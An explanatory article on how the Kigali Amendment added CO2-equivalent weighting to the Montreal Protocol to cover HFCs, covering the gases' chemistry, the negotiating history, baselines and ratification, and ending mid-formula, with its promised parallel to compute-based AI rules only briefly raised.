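# The Kigali Amendment's change from ozone-depletion to CO2-equivalent weighting, and its use as a precedent for AI rules

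## Background: the ozone treaty, its gases and its two scales

The Kigali Amendment is a 2016 change to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries cut their use of industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. It brought hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) under the treaty. HFCs are strong greenhouse gases but do not deplete ozone, so the treaty's existing scale, which weights gases by ozone depletion, would have scored them all at zero. The amendment therefore added a second scale, tonnes of CO2 equivalent. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. AI rules face a similar difficulty when they single out models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for how dangerous the models are.

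### The gases

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Industry used them as refrigerants, spray-can propellants, solvents and foaming agents, largely because they do not burn and react with almost nothing. Because they are so unreactive, nothing near the ground removes them, and over years they rise into the stratosphere, where most of the world's ozone lies, roughly 15 to 35 km above the surface. There, high-energy ultraviolet light splits the molecule and frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can react again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in an unreactive compound. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, causing more skin cancer, cataracts and damage to plants.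 Bromine destroys ozone in the same way but more efficiently, so the treaty also covers halons, the bromine-containing gases once common in fire extinguishers.

How much a gas harms the ozone layer depends a good deal on where it breaks down. In *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, an annex to the 2022 scientific assessment of the ozone layer, Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues give atmospheric lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. Their figures imply that about 95 per cent of CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, where its chlorine can destroy ozone.

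The first replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). They still contain chlorine, but they also contain hydrogen, which allows reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere to break them down. HCFC-22, for decades a standard gas in air conditioners, lasts 11.6 years in the atmosphere, and only about a tenth of it breaks down in the stratosphere. A tonne of it therefore destroys far less ozone than a tonne of CFC, but it still destroys some, and the parties later scheduled the HCFCs for phase-out too.

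HFCs came next, and they contain no chlorine or bromine. HFC-134a, for example, replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioning and household refrigerators. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes this succession and explains that HFCs spare the ozone layer but are very powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs and HCFCs are also greenhouse gases, so phasing them out slowed warming even before anyone controlled HFCs. A fourth family, the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), has a carbon-carbon double bond that makes the molecules break down sooner, so they warm the climate much less per tonne.

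### What the treaty limits

The central rule of the 1987 text was that, from July 1989, a party's yearly consumption of the five listed CFCs, weighted for ozone damage, could not exceed its 1986 level. Later steps lowered the limit, eventually to zero. The rule involves a harm, an activity, a unit of count and a baseline. These need to be distinguished because the Kigali Amendment did not treat all four alike.

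The harm is the loss of ozone, but whether a government complies with the rule in a given year does not depend on the size of the ozone hole. This is reasonable because gases from all countries mix in the air and linger for decades, so nobody could trace a particular loss of ozone to one country's refrigerant sales last year.

The treaty controls two activities, production and consumption, and gives both words special meanings. The *Montreal Protocol* excludes from "production" any amount used up entirely as feedstock for other chemicals, and any amount recycled and reused. "Consumption" means production plus imports minus exports, so it measures how much new gas a country adds to its own market, not how much it emits. A refrigerator's charge of CFC-12 is counted when a factory makes the gas or an importer brings it into the country. The gas may leak out twenty years later, or never, if a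 technician recovers it and has it destroyed.

The treaty measures gases in weighted tonnes. Parties multiply the mass of each gas by a weight, a factor for how harmful that gas is, and then add up the results. The treaty calls this total the "calculated level", and it is the quantity that the law caps.

The baseline is the past level from which the treaty measures a party's required cuts, such as the 1986 figure for CFCs. The choice of baseline is separate from the choice of unit. A 50 per cent cut from a year of heavy use allows more use than the same cut from a year of light use, whatever weights are used to add up the gases.

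Baselines and deadlines also differ between two classes of party. According to the Ozone Secretariat, Article 5 parties, named after the article that sets their terms, are developing countries whose consumption of ozone-depleting substances was below 0.3 kg per head when the Protocol entered into force for them. These countries, which include China and India, get later deadlines and can draw on the treaty's Multilateral Fund to pay for the change of equipment. All other countries, broadly the industrialised ones, are non-Article 5 parties. Non-Article 5 parties had to phase out CFCs by 1996, with some exemptions. Article 5 parties had until 2010, and they measured their cuts from their average consumption for 1995 to 1997, which let their consumption grow first. Other substances follow the same pattern. For methyl bromide, a pesticide, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the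 Parties* gave Article 5 parties a baseline of their average for 1995 to 1998.

### Ozone-depletion potential and the original sum

The 1987 text weights each gas by its ozone-depletion potential (ODP). *Terminology*, a glossary from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), defines ODP as the ozone loss that a given mass of a gas causes after its release, divided by the loss that the same mass of CFC-11 causes. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of 1. The definition sets no time limit, so an ODP covers the gas's whole stay in the atmosphere.

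Scientists get the number either from atmospheric models or from a shortcut that Burkholder and colleagues set out. For a gas with chlorine in it, the shortcut is

ODP = (n / 3) × (f / f₁₁) × (τ / τ₁₁) × (M₁₁ / M)

where n is the number of chlorine atoms in the molecule (CFC-11 has three), f is the fraction of its chlorine that the gas releases in the stratosphere, τ is its lifetime and M its molecular mass. The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11. HCFC-22 makes a good example. One chlorine atom instead of three, and 11.6 years instead of 52, bring the figure down to about 0.07. The molecule is lighter than CFC-11, so a tonne holds about 1.6 times as many of them, and that lifts it back to 0.12. But HCFC-22 gives up only about a third as much of its chlorine in the stratosphere, and the final value is 0.038. For an HFC, n is zero, so the whole product is zero, however much of the gas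 there is and however long it lasts. Bromine goes the other way. Each bromine atom counts for about 60 chlorine atoms, and the treaty gives halon-1301 an ODP of 10.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, in the original 1987 wording, turns these weights into a party's calculated levels. The party takes the gases one group at a time (the five CFCs form one group and three halons another) and does two sums:

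calculated production = the total, over all gases in the group, of tonnes produced × ODP

calculated consumption = calculated production + calculated imports − calculated exports

Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (ODP 1.0), imports 200 tonnes of CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-12. Its calculated consumption is 1,000 + 160 − 300, or 860 ODP tonnes. To discourage countries from staying outside the treaty, from 1993 a country could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so it had to count that gas as its own consumption.

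Because the cap applies to the group's total, the weights work as exchange rates between its gases. A party that gives up 100 tonnes of CFC-12 may consume 125 tonnes of CFC-113 instead and stay at the same calculated level. It cannot use the saving for halons, which have their own cap. Adding HFCs to the treaty under the same arithmetic would not have limited them. Their ozone-depletion weight is zero, so any tonnage would have counted as zero, and a percentage cut would have required no reduction.

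### Global warming potential

Global warming potential (GWP) does for the climate what ODP does for ozone, with carbon dioxide as the reference gas. Take one kilogram of a gas released today, add up the extra heating it causes over a fixed period, and divide by the same sum for one kilogram of CO2:

GWP = (heating from 1 kg of the gas over the period) / (heating from 1 kg of CO2 over the period)

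"Heating" here means radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. The Kigali Amendment uses GWPs calculated over 100 years. Multiplying a gas's mass by its GWP gives its CO2 equivalent (CO2e), so one tonne of a gas with a GWP of 1,000 counts as 1,000 tonnes CO2e.

Unlike ODP, GWP has to be calculated over a chosen period, and the choice changes the result a lot. HFC-134a has an atmospheric lifetime of 13.5 years, so it does nearly all its heating early, while part of the CO2 it is compared with stays in the air for centuries. Burkholder and colleagues therefore give HFC-134a a GWP of 4,060 over 20 years, 1,470 over 100 years and 420 over 500 years. For HFC-23, which has a lifetime of 228 years, the figures are 12,400, 14,700 and 10,600. Measurement cannot settle which period is right, because the choice depends on how much weight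 one wants to put on the next few decades.

ODP and GWP are both ratios without units, which makes them convenient for a treaty. The treaty lists one number beside each gas, and an official can combine these numbers with trade records to work out the country's calculated level. Nobody has to run an atmospheric model to check whether a party has complied. Both weights describe a tonne of gas that reaches the air, but the treaty mostly applies them to tonnes made or sold. The two amounts should converge over the long run, because most gas eventually escapes, but they can differ widely in any one year.

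Because the ODPs are printed in the treaty, they also rarely change. A footnote in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* describes them as estimates that the parties will review and revise from time to time. The parties have occasionally revised them, as in 1995, when they lowered methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, but most of the old values remain. The printed values determine whether a country has kept within its limit, even when newer estimates differ. The treaty still lists CFC-12 at 1.0 and HCFC-22 at 0.055, while Burkholder and colleagues now give 0.75 and 0.038. For some less common HCFCs, chemists could offer only a range, and the treaty uses the highest value in it.

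### Three gases on both scales

The table measures 100 tonnes each of one CFC, one HCFC and one HFC on both scales. The weights for the CFC and the HCFC, and the GWP of HFC-134a, come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the text that delegates adopted at Kigali. That text gives no ODP for HFCs, so the table uses the scientific value, which is zero.

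| Gas (100 tonnes of each) | ODP | ODP tonnes | GWP (100 years) | Tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 100 | 10,900 | 1,090,000 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 5.5 | 1,810 | 181,000 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 0 | 1,430 | 143,000 |

A manufacturer that replaces CFC-12 with the same mass of HFC-134a removes all of the ozone damage and about 87 per cent of the warming. That is a large improvement on both scales, so the move to HFCs was not simply a mistake. But when HFC-134a replaces HCFC-22, the ODP column falls from 5.5 to zero while the CO2e column falls by only about a fifth. If the market for cooling grows by more than a quarter in the meantime, as it easily can, total warming from these gases rises even though ozone depletion, the treaty's original measure, has fallen to zero.

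The two scales also give the older gases different relative weights. CFC-12 counts about 18 times as much as HCFC-22 in ODP tonnes, but about six times as much in CO2e. A party required to limit its ODP total would therefore choose different gases to cut first than one required to limit its CO2e total. No single factor converts ODP tonnes to CO2e, so converting a total requires a record of which gases went into it.

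The Kigali Amendment added a second scale for HFCs and kept the first for the older gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, in its current wording, has parties use GWPs when they calculate levels for the HFC limits. For the limits on CFCs, halons, HCFCs and the other ozone-depleting substances, they still multiply by ODP. The treaty's annex now lists both numbers for HCFC-22, but the GWP is used only in the HFC rules, and the cap on HCFC-22 itself is still in ODP tonnes.

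## Why an ozone treaty took in gases that it scored as harmless

Governments that wanted the Montreal Protocol to limit HFCs had to explain why an ozone treaty should cover gases with an ozone-depletion weight of zero. They argued that the treaty's own phase-outs were driving industry to HFCs, that the parties had the legal authority to deal with the resulting warming, and that limits on production suited HFCs better than limits on emissions. Opponents disputed all three claims, and the parties took from 2009 to 2016 to agree.

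### The phase-outs were shifting harm to the climate

The debate began with *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007), which estimated how much warming the treaty had already prevented. The researchers reconstructed actual emissions of ozone-depleting gases up to 2004 from air measurements and production records, and assumed that countries would comply with the treaty afterwards. They compared this with a scenario without the treaty, in which emissions grew by 2 to 3 per cent a year from 1987. To convert emissions to CO2e, they multiplied the amount of each gas by its 100-year GWP. Emissions of these gases in 2010 were 15 to 18 billion tonnes CO2e in the scenario without the treaty, compared with 1.4 billion with it.

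Two effects offset part of the difference. Ozone is a greenhouse gas, so a thinner ozone layer cools the climate a little, and by protecting ozone the treaty gave up some of that cooling. Velders and colleagues put this loss at about 3 billion tonnes a year and HFC emissions at another 0.9 billion, which left a net saving of 9.7 to 12.5 billion tonnes a year. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission targets for industrialised countries under the UN climate convention, aimed to bring emissions about 2 billion tonnes a year below their expected level by roughly the same date.

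The size of the saving depends on the assumed growth rate. According to the 2007 study, governments would almost certainly have put CFCs into the Kyoto Protocol if there had been no ozone treaty. Even so, the Montreal Protocol, which had no climate target, seems to have done several times more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol's first round of climate targets.

Up to then, HFCs had cancelled only a small part of the gain. But the researchers warned that a faster HCFC phase-out might increase the use of HFCs and lose some of the benefit, because the HFC blends then replacing HCFC-22 had higher GWPs than HCFC-22.

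In September 2007, six months after the paper appeared, the parties agreed on a faster phase-out of HCFCs anyway. Under the old rules, developing countries could have held their HCFC consumption at its 2015 level until 2040. Under the new ones, they had to freeze it in 2013, cut it by 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025, and all but end it by 2030. The parties also agreed to promote substitutes that did the least harm to the climate. But the treaty's limits did not account for warming, so a country that replaced HCFC-22 with a strongly warming HFC met them just as well as one that chose ammonia.

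Velders, Fahey and colleagues (2009), in *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing*, based their projections on what industrialised countries had used in place of HCFCs. For every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, 35 tonnes of demand went to the HFC blend R-404A, 55 to another blend, R-410A, and 10 to technologies without fluorocarbons. With the GWPs that delegates later adopted at Kigali, R-404A has a value of about 3,920 and R-410A about 2,090, against 1,810 for HCFC-22. The original 100 tonnes therefore count as 5.5 ODP tonnes and 181,000 tonnes CO2e. Their replacements count as zero ODP tonnes and about 252,000 tonnes CO2e, a 39 per cent rise in potential warming. The replacements for HCFCs in insulating foam had less warming potential, and for the whole mix of HCFCs in developing countries the same calculation gives a rise of about 24 per cent.

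The 2009 study applied this pattern to developing countries, where the researchers expected demand to grow by 3.8 to 6.3 per cent a year as their economies grew. They assumed that HFCs and other substitutes would meet any demand for HCFCs above the treaty's limit, in the same proportions, until HFC use per head reached the level projected for the United States in 2020. They also assumed that new gas would join a "bank" of gas held in equipment, and that a fixed fraction would leak each year.

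With no new rules, HFC emissions would reach 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes CO2e a year in 2050. That equals 9 to 19 per cent of projected CO2 emissions without climate policy, or 28 to 45 per cent of the much lower CO2 emissions needed to hold CO2 at 450 parts per million. The faster HCFC phase-out would cut HCFC emissions, but HFCs would replace them, and the combined emissions of CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs would rise slightly, by at most 0.4 billion tonnes CO2e a year.

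These numbers call for some caution. The replacement pattern came from an analysis by DuPont, which employed one of the authors. DuPont and other chemical companies had announced new refrigerants with low GWPs by 2007, so DuPont could expect to gain from controls on the old ones. The projections also depend heavily on the time horizon. HFC consumption in 2050 is 6.4 to 9.9 billion tonnes CO2e with 100-year GWPs, 12.6 to 20.0 billion with 20-year GWPs and 2.1 to 3.2 billion with 500-year GWPs. The Ozone Secretariat now projects emissions of 4.26 billion tonnes in 2050 without the amendment, which is below the whole of the 2009 range.

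Measurements of the air supported the starting point, however. In 2007 emissions of HFC-125 and HFC-143a, the main ingredients of R-404A, were two to three times what an older set of UN scenarios had assumed. Growth did continue, and by 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat, a rate that doubles it every five to seven years.

The treaty may be only partly to blame for the growth of HFCs. Families in growing economies were buying refrigerators and air conditioners, and would have done so without the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the growth of HFCs to both the phase-outs and the rising number of appliances. The treaty also did not increase warming compared with having no treaty, because many of those appliances would otherwise have run on CFCs, which warm the climate more. The premise requires only that the treaty shifted growing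 demand towards gases it did not limit, and it did.

### Whether HFCs are harmless to ozone

HFCs contain no chlorine, and research in the 1990s found that their breakdown products destroy a negligible amount of ozone. In October 2015, a year before Kigali, Hurwitz, Fleming and colleagues at NASA reported in *Ozone depletion by hydrofluorocarbons* that HFCs do deplete ozone slightly, because they trap heat. In the team's atmospheric model, this heat warms the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that already destroy ozone there. It also strengthens the upward flow of air in the tropics, which brings ozone-poor air from below. Counting these effects, the team estimated ODPs of 0.00039 to 0.030 for HFCs, about 100 times the earlier estimates.

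The effect is still small. NASA estimated a loss of 0.035 per cent of the world's ozone by 2050, and a tonne of CFC-11 destroys about 400 times as much ozone as a tonne of HFCs. The highest ODP in the range for HFCs is above the 0.02 that the treaty assigns to HCFC-123, which the parties are phasing out. But the comparison understates HCFC-123's effect on ozone, because its figure reflects its chlorine and leaves out the heat it traps.

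Whether HFCs reduce ozone overall is unclear. The 2015 result came from a two-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as the same along each line of latitude. Hurwitz, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ozone and Climate Impacts of Hydrofluorocarbons*, reported that a three-dimensional model with an ocean confirmed the effect for 2050. Dupuy, Akiyoshi and Yamashita (2021), in *Impact of unmitigated HFC emissions on stratospheric ozone*, ran two other three-dimensional models to the end of the century, with and without HFCs. They found losses at some heights, gains at others, and a small net gain in total ozone. The two models gave different results for the far north. All these projections assume that HFC use keeps growing unchecked, which the Kigali limits have made much less likely.

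If this kind of indirect effect were enough to bring a gas into the treaty, the case for including CO2 would be stronger than the case for any HFC. *Learn About HFCs and the Ozone Layer* (2020), an industry leaflet, quotes the 2018 scientific assessment as saying that CO2, methane and nitrous oxide will be the main causes of change in stratospheric ozone outside the Antarctic after 2050, if countries comply with the Protocol.

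HFC factories probably cause more ozone loss than HFCs themselves. Manufacturers make some HFCs from CFCs and HCFCs, or produce those gases as by-products, and some of these gases escape. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* estimates that in 2015 to 2019 each tonne of HFC-134a came with leaks of about 0.021 ODP tonnes, and each tonne of HFC-125 with about 0.006. For HFC-134a that is around eight times the effect implied by NASA's comparison with CFC-11. As production grew, the leaks from making HFC-134a rose from about 2,000 ODP tonnes in 2004 to 4,900 in 2019. Some of the escaping CFCs last for centuries, so much of the damage will come long after the leaks. These findings came after the Kigali negotiations, but they give reason to expect that cutting HFCs will also help the ozone layer.

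### Whether the parties had the authority

The Montreal Protocol's parent treaty is the Vienna Convention of 1985, and both sides argued over what the Convention permits. As du Toit (2024) sets out in *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, the Convention requires parties to protect health and the environment against adverse effects from "human activities which modify or are likely to modify the ozone layer". Its definition of adverse effects includes "changes in climate" that do significant harm to people, ecosystems or useful materials.

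So climate harm counts, but only if it comes from an activity that changes the ozone layer. Making and releasing CFCs is plainly such an activity, but doing the same with HFCs is one only if their small indirect effect on ozone counts. Read literally, the wording may let it count. It requires that the activity modify the ozone layer, in either direction, and cause significant harm, but not that the harm result from the change in ozone. On this reading, a tiny effect on ozone would be enough for the treaty to cover a large effect on climate. But the same reading would also allow an ozone treaty to regulate CO2 from power stations, which no party was proposing.

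Supporters also argued that the parties were responsible for HFCs, which were on the market in such quantities because the parties had ordered the removal of CFCs and HCFCs. In 2010 Canada, Mexico, the United States, Micronesia, Kenya, the Philippines and others spoke of a legal and moral responsibility to deal with HFCs under the Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat's account of the legal basis relies on the Vienna Convention's duty to prevent adverse effects, including changes in climate that affect the ozone layer.

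Opponents replied that HFCs were the business of the climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol, which already listed them. China, India, Malaysia and the Dominican Republic took this position in 2009, and Argentina, Brazil and Cuba did so in 2010. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states later became some of the firmest opponents. The Montreal Protocol's preamble gave the opponents some support, since it describes the goal as eliminating substances that deplete the ozone layer. According to du Toit, they also objected that the Montreal Protocol's money was limited, that countries had not yet solved the problems of phasing out HCFCs, and that talks on the next round of Kyoto targets were still going on.

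The choice of treaty also determined which countries would have to cut HFCs. The Kyoto Protocol set no emission targets for developing countries, while the Montreal Protocol sets binding limits for all parties, with later dates for Article 5 parties. Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism even let factories in developing countries earn money from an HFC. Factories that make HCFC-22, of which China and India were major producers, also produce HFC-23, an unwanted by-product with a GWP of 14,800. They could claim carbon credits for destroying it. Du Toit calls this a perverse incentive, because a factory could earn more by creating more HFC-23 to destroy. This income shrank in 2013, when the European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its emissions trading scheme.

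Some opponents also feared that rich countries would use action on HFCs as an excuse to do less about CO2. The fear was reasonable given the relative size of the possible climate benefits. In a summary of the 2007 study, Velders and colleagues' own institute noted that new cuts under the Kyoto Protocol could do far more for the climate than any further steps under the Montreal Protocol.

The negotiators left the climate treaties as they were. Under Article III of the amendment, HFCs remain within the commitments of the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Countries therefore still report and count HFC emissions under the climate treaties, while the Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption. China and the United States had outlined the same division in June 2013, when Presidents Xi and Obama agreed to work on an HFC phase-down through the Montreal Protocol and keep emissions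 accounting under the climate convention.

This compromise left open what the Vienna Convention means. It could do so because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so no government would face HFC limits it had not accepted. The legal argument gave opponents a respectable reason to refuse negotiations, but it mattered much less once they decided they could accept a deal on good enough terms.

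### Limiting production instead of emissions

Enforcing a limit on HFC emissions requires knowing how much gas is leaking. By 2009 HFCs were leaking from hundreds of millions of pieces of equipment, but only a few companies made the gas. Velders and colleagues argued in their 2009 study that this made limits on consumption easier to enforce. The Protocol already had the licensing systems and trade reports for such limits, and customs officers had two decades of practice with CFCs.

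The 2009 study also modelled several possible rules. The Lieberman-Warner Climate Security Act, a 2008 US Senate bill that never became law, would have cut American HFC consumption by 70 per cent, avoiding 13 to 14 billion tonnes CO2e of consumption by 2050. A worldwide ban on high-GWP gases in car air conditioning would have avoided 7 to 10 billion. A global freeze, in 2014 for developed countries and 2024 for developing ones, followed by cuts of 4 per cent a year, would have avoided 106 to 171 billion, and the warming effect of HFCs would have peaked around 2040. These results support a treaty with worldwide membership, although a global limit on emissions would have had the same coverage.

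Limits on production don't affect the gas already in equipment, so a country that relies on them alone has to wait for old equipment to wear out. Velders and colleagues cite a comparison for Germany in which repairing leaks and recovering gas reduced emissions more in the short term, while consumption limits had more potential in the long term. If a country limits only emissions, the stock of HFCs in its equipment usually keeps growing, and someone has to manage it and eventually destroy it. The negotiators chose the long-term benefit. They made an exception for HFC-23, because most of it is factory waste and a limit on sales would hardly reduce it. The amendment requires producers to destroy this gas as far as practicable, and governments to report each factory's emissions.

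A limit on supply is tolerable only if users have alternatives, and the supporters' evidence that they did was good but incomplete. In 2007 Velders and colleagues reported that about 80 per cent of the use of ozone-depleting gases that would otherwise have occurred had ended without a switch to other fluorocarbons. Companies had changed their products and processes, or done without. A European rule against gases with a GWP above 150 in new cars' air conditioning had already led firms to try CO2 and other refrigerants. IGSD's *Reducing Production of Super Greenhouse Gas Under Montreal Protocol* (2012), a press release from a Washington advocacy group, said a *Science* paper by Velders and others had concluded that low-impact substitutes were available and that users could adopt them quickly.

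But hydrocarbons burn and ammonia is toxic. The 2009 study described both as suitable for small refrigerators or expertly run industrial plants, but less suitable for consumer equipment that needs a large charge of gas. It projected that alternatives without fluorocarbons would replace a smaller share of HFCs than they had of CFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's retrospective account, substitutes existed for many uses but not all. Ten years after Kigali, makers of medical inhalers are still introducing new propellants, and some aircraft fire-suppression systems have no fully workable alternative. These gaps help to explain why the amendment requires cuts of 80 to 85 per cent rather than a complete phase-out.

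The Montreal Protocol also had a fund to help developing countries with their costs. Du Toit recounts that most developing countries stayed out of the Protocol at first because it offered them no such help. The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund in 1990, and China, India and Brazil then joined the Protocol. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Using an existing fund avoided years of argument over a new one, and recipients already had experience of being paid through it. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) puts the cost at under 10 cents per tonne CO2e if all the fund's costs are charged to climate protection. That figure comes from campaigners and mostly reflects CFCs, which were cheap to replace and had very high GWPs, so it is a poor guide to the cost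 of replacing HFCs.

### From the first proposals to Kigali

Micronesia and Mauritius, island states vulnerable to rising seas, made the first formal proposal to add HFCs to the ozone treaty in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a joint proposal later that year, according to an IGSD press release issued the same day. The G8, a group of large industrialised countries, also acknowledged in 2009 that the HCFC phase-out was causing a rapid rise in HFC use. It promised to work for reductions under "the appropriate framework", without specifying which treaty it meant.

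For the next few years supporters resubmitted their proposals and opponents refused to negotiate on the wording. The 2013 agreement between Xi and Obama weakened the opposition, since China had been one of its leading members. India's position changed more visibly in 2015, when it submitted its own amendment and was therefore arguing about terms.

In 2015 the parties had four rival texts, one from Canada, Mexico and the United States, one from the European Union, one from a group of mostly Pacific island states and one from India. All four measured HFCs in CO2 equivalent. The unit seems to have caused little trouble, and there was no obvious alternative. In ODP tonnes, every HFC would have counted as zero. Plain tonnes would have counted HFC-152 and HFC-23 equally, although a tonne of HFC-23 has about 280 times the warming effect. The climate treaties had also made CO2 equivalent familiar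 to every government.

The texts differed much more over the years from which countries would measure their cuts.

| Text | Baseline years, developing countries | Baseline years, industrialised countries | First limit for developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Mexico, United States | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2021 |
| European Union | 2015–2016 | 2009–2012 | 2019 |
| Island states | 2015–2017 | 2011–2013 | 2020 |
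| India | 2028–2030 | 2013–2015 | 2031 |
| Kigali, most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 2011–2013 | 2024 |
| Kigali, later group | 2024–2026 | not applicable | 2028 |

The years in the table are for HFC consumption, and every text also added some allowance for HCFCs. The proposed years were within a few years of each other for industrialised countries but up to 17 years apart for developing countries, where consumption was growing quickly. A country whose consumption grew by 10 per cent a year would use about five times as much HFC in 2029 as in 2012, so India's text would have given it a baseline roughly five times as high as the North American text would, before any allowance for HCFCs.

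In Dubai in November 2015, the parties agreed to work within the Montreal Protocol towards an HFC amendment in 2016. This largely ended the dispute about which treaty should deal with HFCs. In return, the parties committed to look first for solutions to the objectors' practical problems, including funding, more time for developing countries, and exemptions for countries where air conditioners have to work in extreme heat. In June 2016, India and the United States jointly declared that they would work for an amendment that year, with more money from donors for the Multilateral Fund.

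Delegates reached agreement in Kigali at 7.45 a.m. on 15 October 2016, after negotiating all night. Most developing countries, including China, got a baseline of 2020 to 2022. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Arab states of the Gulf got a baseline of 2024 to 2026 and a first limit in 2028. India had accepted a baseline four years earlier than it proposed in 2015. The North American countries had accepted baselines later than they proposed that year, by nine years for most developing countries and thirteen for the later group. Industrialised countries took the baseline years that the North American and island states' proposals had set out for them.

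The largest concession was extra time, but there were others. The amendment lets hot countries delay their cuts for certain kinds of equipment, and it puts off the ban on HFC trade with countries outside the amendment until 2033. Five former Soviet states that count as industrialised, including Russia, got a more generous baseline and an easier start. Developing countries kept their claim on the Multilateral Fund, whose donors had promised more money. Du Toit finds no single cause for the agreement, and also mentions years of quiet work by the Ozone Secretariat and delegates' pride in a treaty with a record of success. These may well have helped, but they had been present since 2009, and the main opponents agreed only after the dates and the funding had changed.

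### Ratification

The amendment needed 20 ratifications to enter into force. It reached that number more than a year before it took effect on 1 January 2019. China and India both ratified it in 2021.

The United States had pushed for the amendment from the beginning but took until 2022 to join, because ratification needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Congress had passed a law in December 2020 that phased down HFCs on nearly the same schedule, so joining required little further change at home. American chemical companies supported ratification because they were selling the substitutes and the 2033 trade ban would have cut them off from HFC markets in other countries. The Senate approved the amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. It also instructed the Secretary of State to propose that the Protocol stop treating China as a developing country, a sign that the later deadlines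 for Article 5 parties remained unpopular in Washington.

By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 included Algeria, Libya, Sudan, Ukraine, Myanmar and Yemen, several of them at war or recovering from it. They also included Iran, Iraq and Qatar, even though these belong to the group with the latest dates, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, two of the five former Soviet states with easier terms. The parties were still paying for the bargain that month, having just agreed at a meeting in Kigali on 695 million dollars for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which 360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years.

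## How the amendment changed the unit of count

The amendment is a list of edits to the Montreal Protocol, many only a few words long. Delegates at Kigali kept the treaty's method for totaling gases and added a second set of weights, for use only in the HFC limits.

### The edits to the text

HFCs first had to become "controlled substances", the treaty's term for the gases under its rules. Article 1 defines the term by reference to the treaty's annexes, so delegates added a new one, Annex F, to the definition and left the rest unchanged. In the version published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, the definition covers a gas "whether existing alone or in a mixture" but excludes gas inside a finished product. A country therefore counts each ingredient of an imported refrigerant blend but not the gas inside imported air conditioners.

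Annex F lists 18 HFCs. Seventeen are in Group I, and HFC-23 is alone in Group II because a separate rule covers its release from factories. The annex gives one number for each gas, its 100-year global warming potential (GWP), and has no column for ozone-depletion potential (ODP).

The Kigali Amendment changed only the weights in the Article 3 formula for a party's calculated levels. Before Kigali, the only weighting rule was to multiply the year's tonnage of each gas by its ODP in the annexes. Delegates kept this rule but added the exception "except as otherwise specified in paragraph 2". They then wrote a paragraph 2, under which each party "shall use the global warming potentials" in the annexes when it calculates levels for the HFC limits.

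Paragraph 2 applies to HCFCs as well as HFCs. Every party's HFC baseline includes an allowance for its past use of HCFCs, and ODP tonnes cannot be added to tonnes CO2e, so the HCFCs needed GWPs too. Delegates added a GWP column to the HCFC table in Annex C. They did the same for the five CFCs in Annex A, because the HCFC baselines of industrialised countries include a small share of their 1989 CFC use. The GWPs for HCFCs and CFCs are used only to calculate HFC baselines.

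The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2J* limits each party's annual consumption of the Annex F gases, "expressed in CO2 equivalents", to a set percentage of its baseline. A party that manufactures HFCs has a parallel limit on production, with a separate baseline. A new paragraph in Article 5 gives developing countries different percentages and dates.

| Parties | Limit as a percentage of baseline, with the year each step starts |
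|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 90 (2019), 60 (2024), 30 (2029), 20 (2034), 15 (2036) |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 95 (2020), 65 (2025), 30 (2029), 20 (2034), 15 (2036) |
| Most developing countries | 100 (2024), 90 (2029), 70 (2035), 50 (2040), 20 (2045) |
| Later group of developing countries | 100 (2028), 90 (2032), 80 (2037), 70 (2042), 15 (2047) |

Smaller edits in the Ozone Secretariat's text of the amendment extend older arrangements to HFCs. Members of a regional bloc such as the European Union may meet the limits jointly if their combined total stays within what Article 2J allows. Every party must license its imports and exports of HFCs, including used and recycled gas, though developing countries could delay this until 2021. The parties may also agree to exempt particular uses from the limits.

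### Why ODPs could not limit HFCs

If delegates had added the HFCs to the list and left Article 3 alone, ODPs of zero would have made both a party's calculated level and its baseline zero. The limit would have read

0 ≤ p × 0

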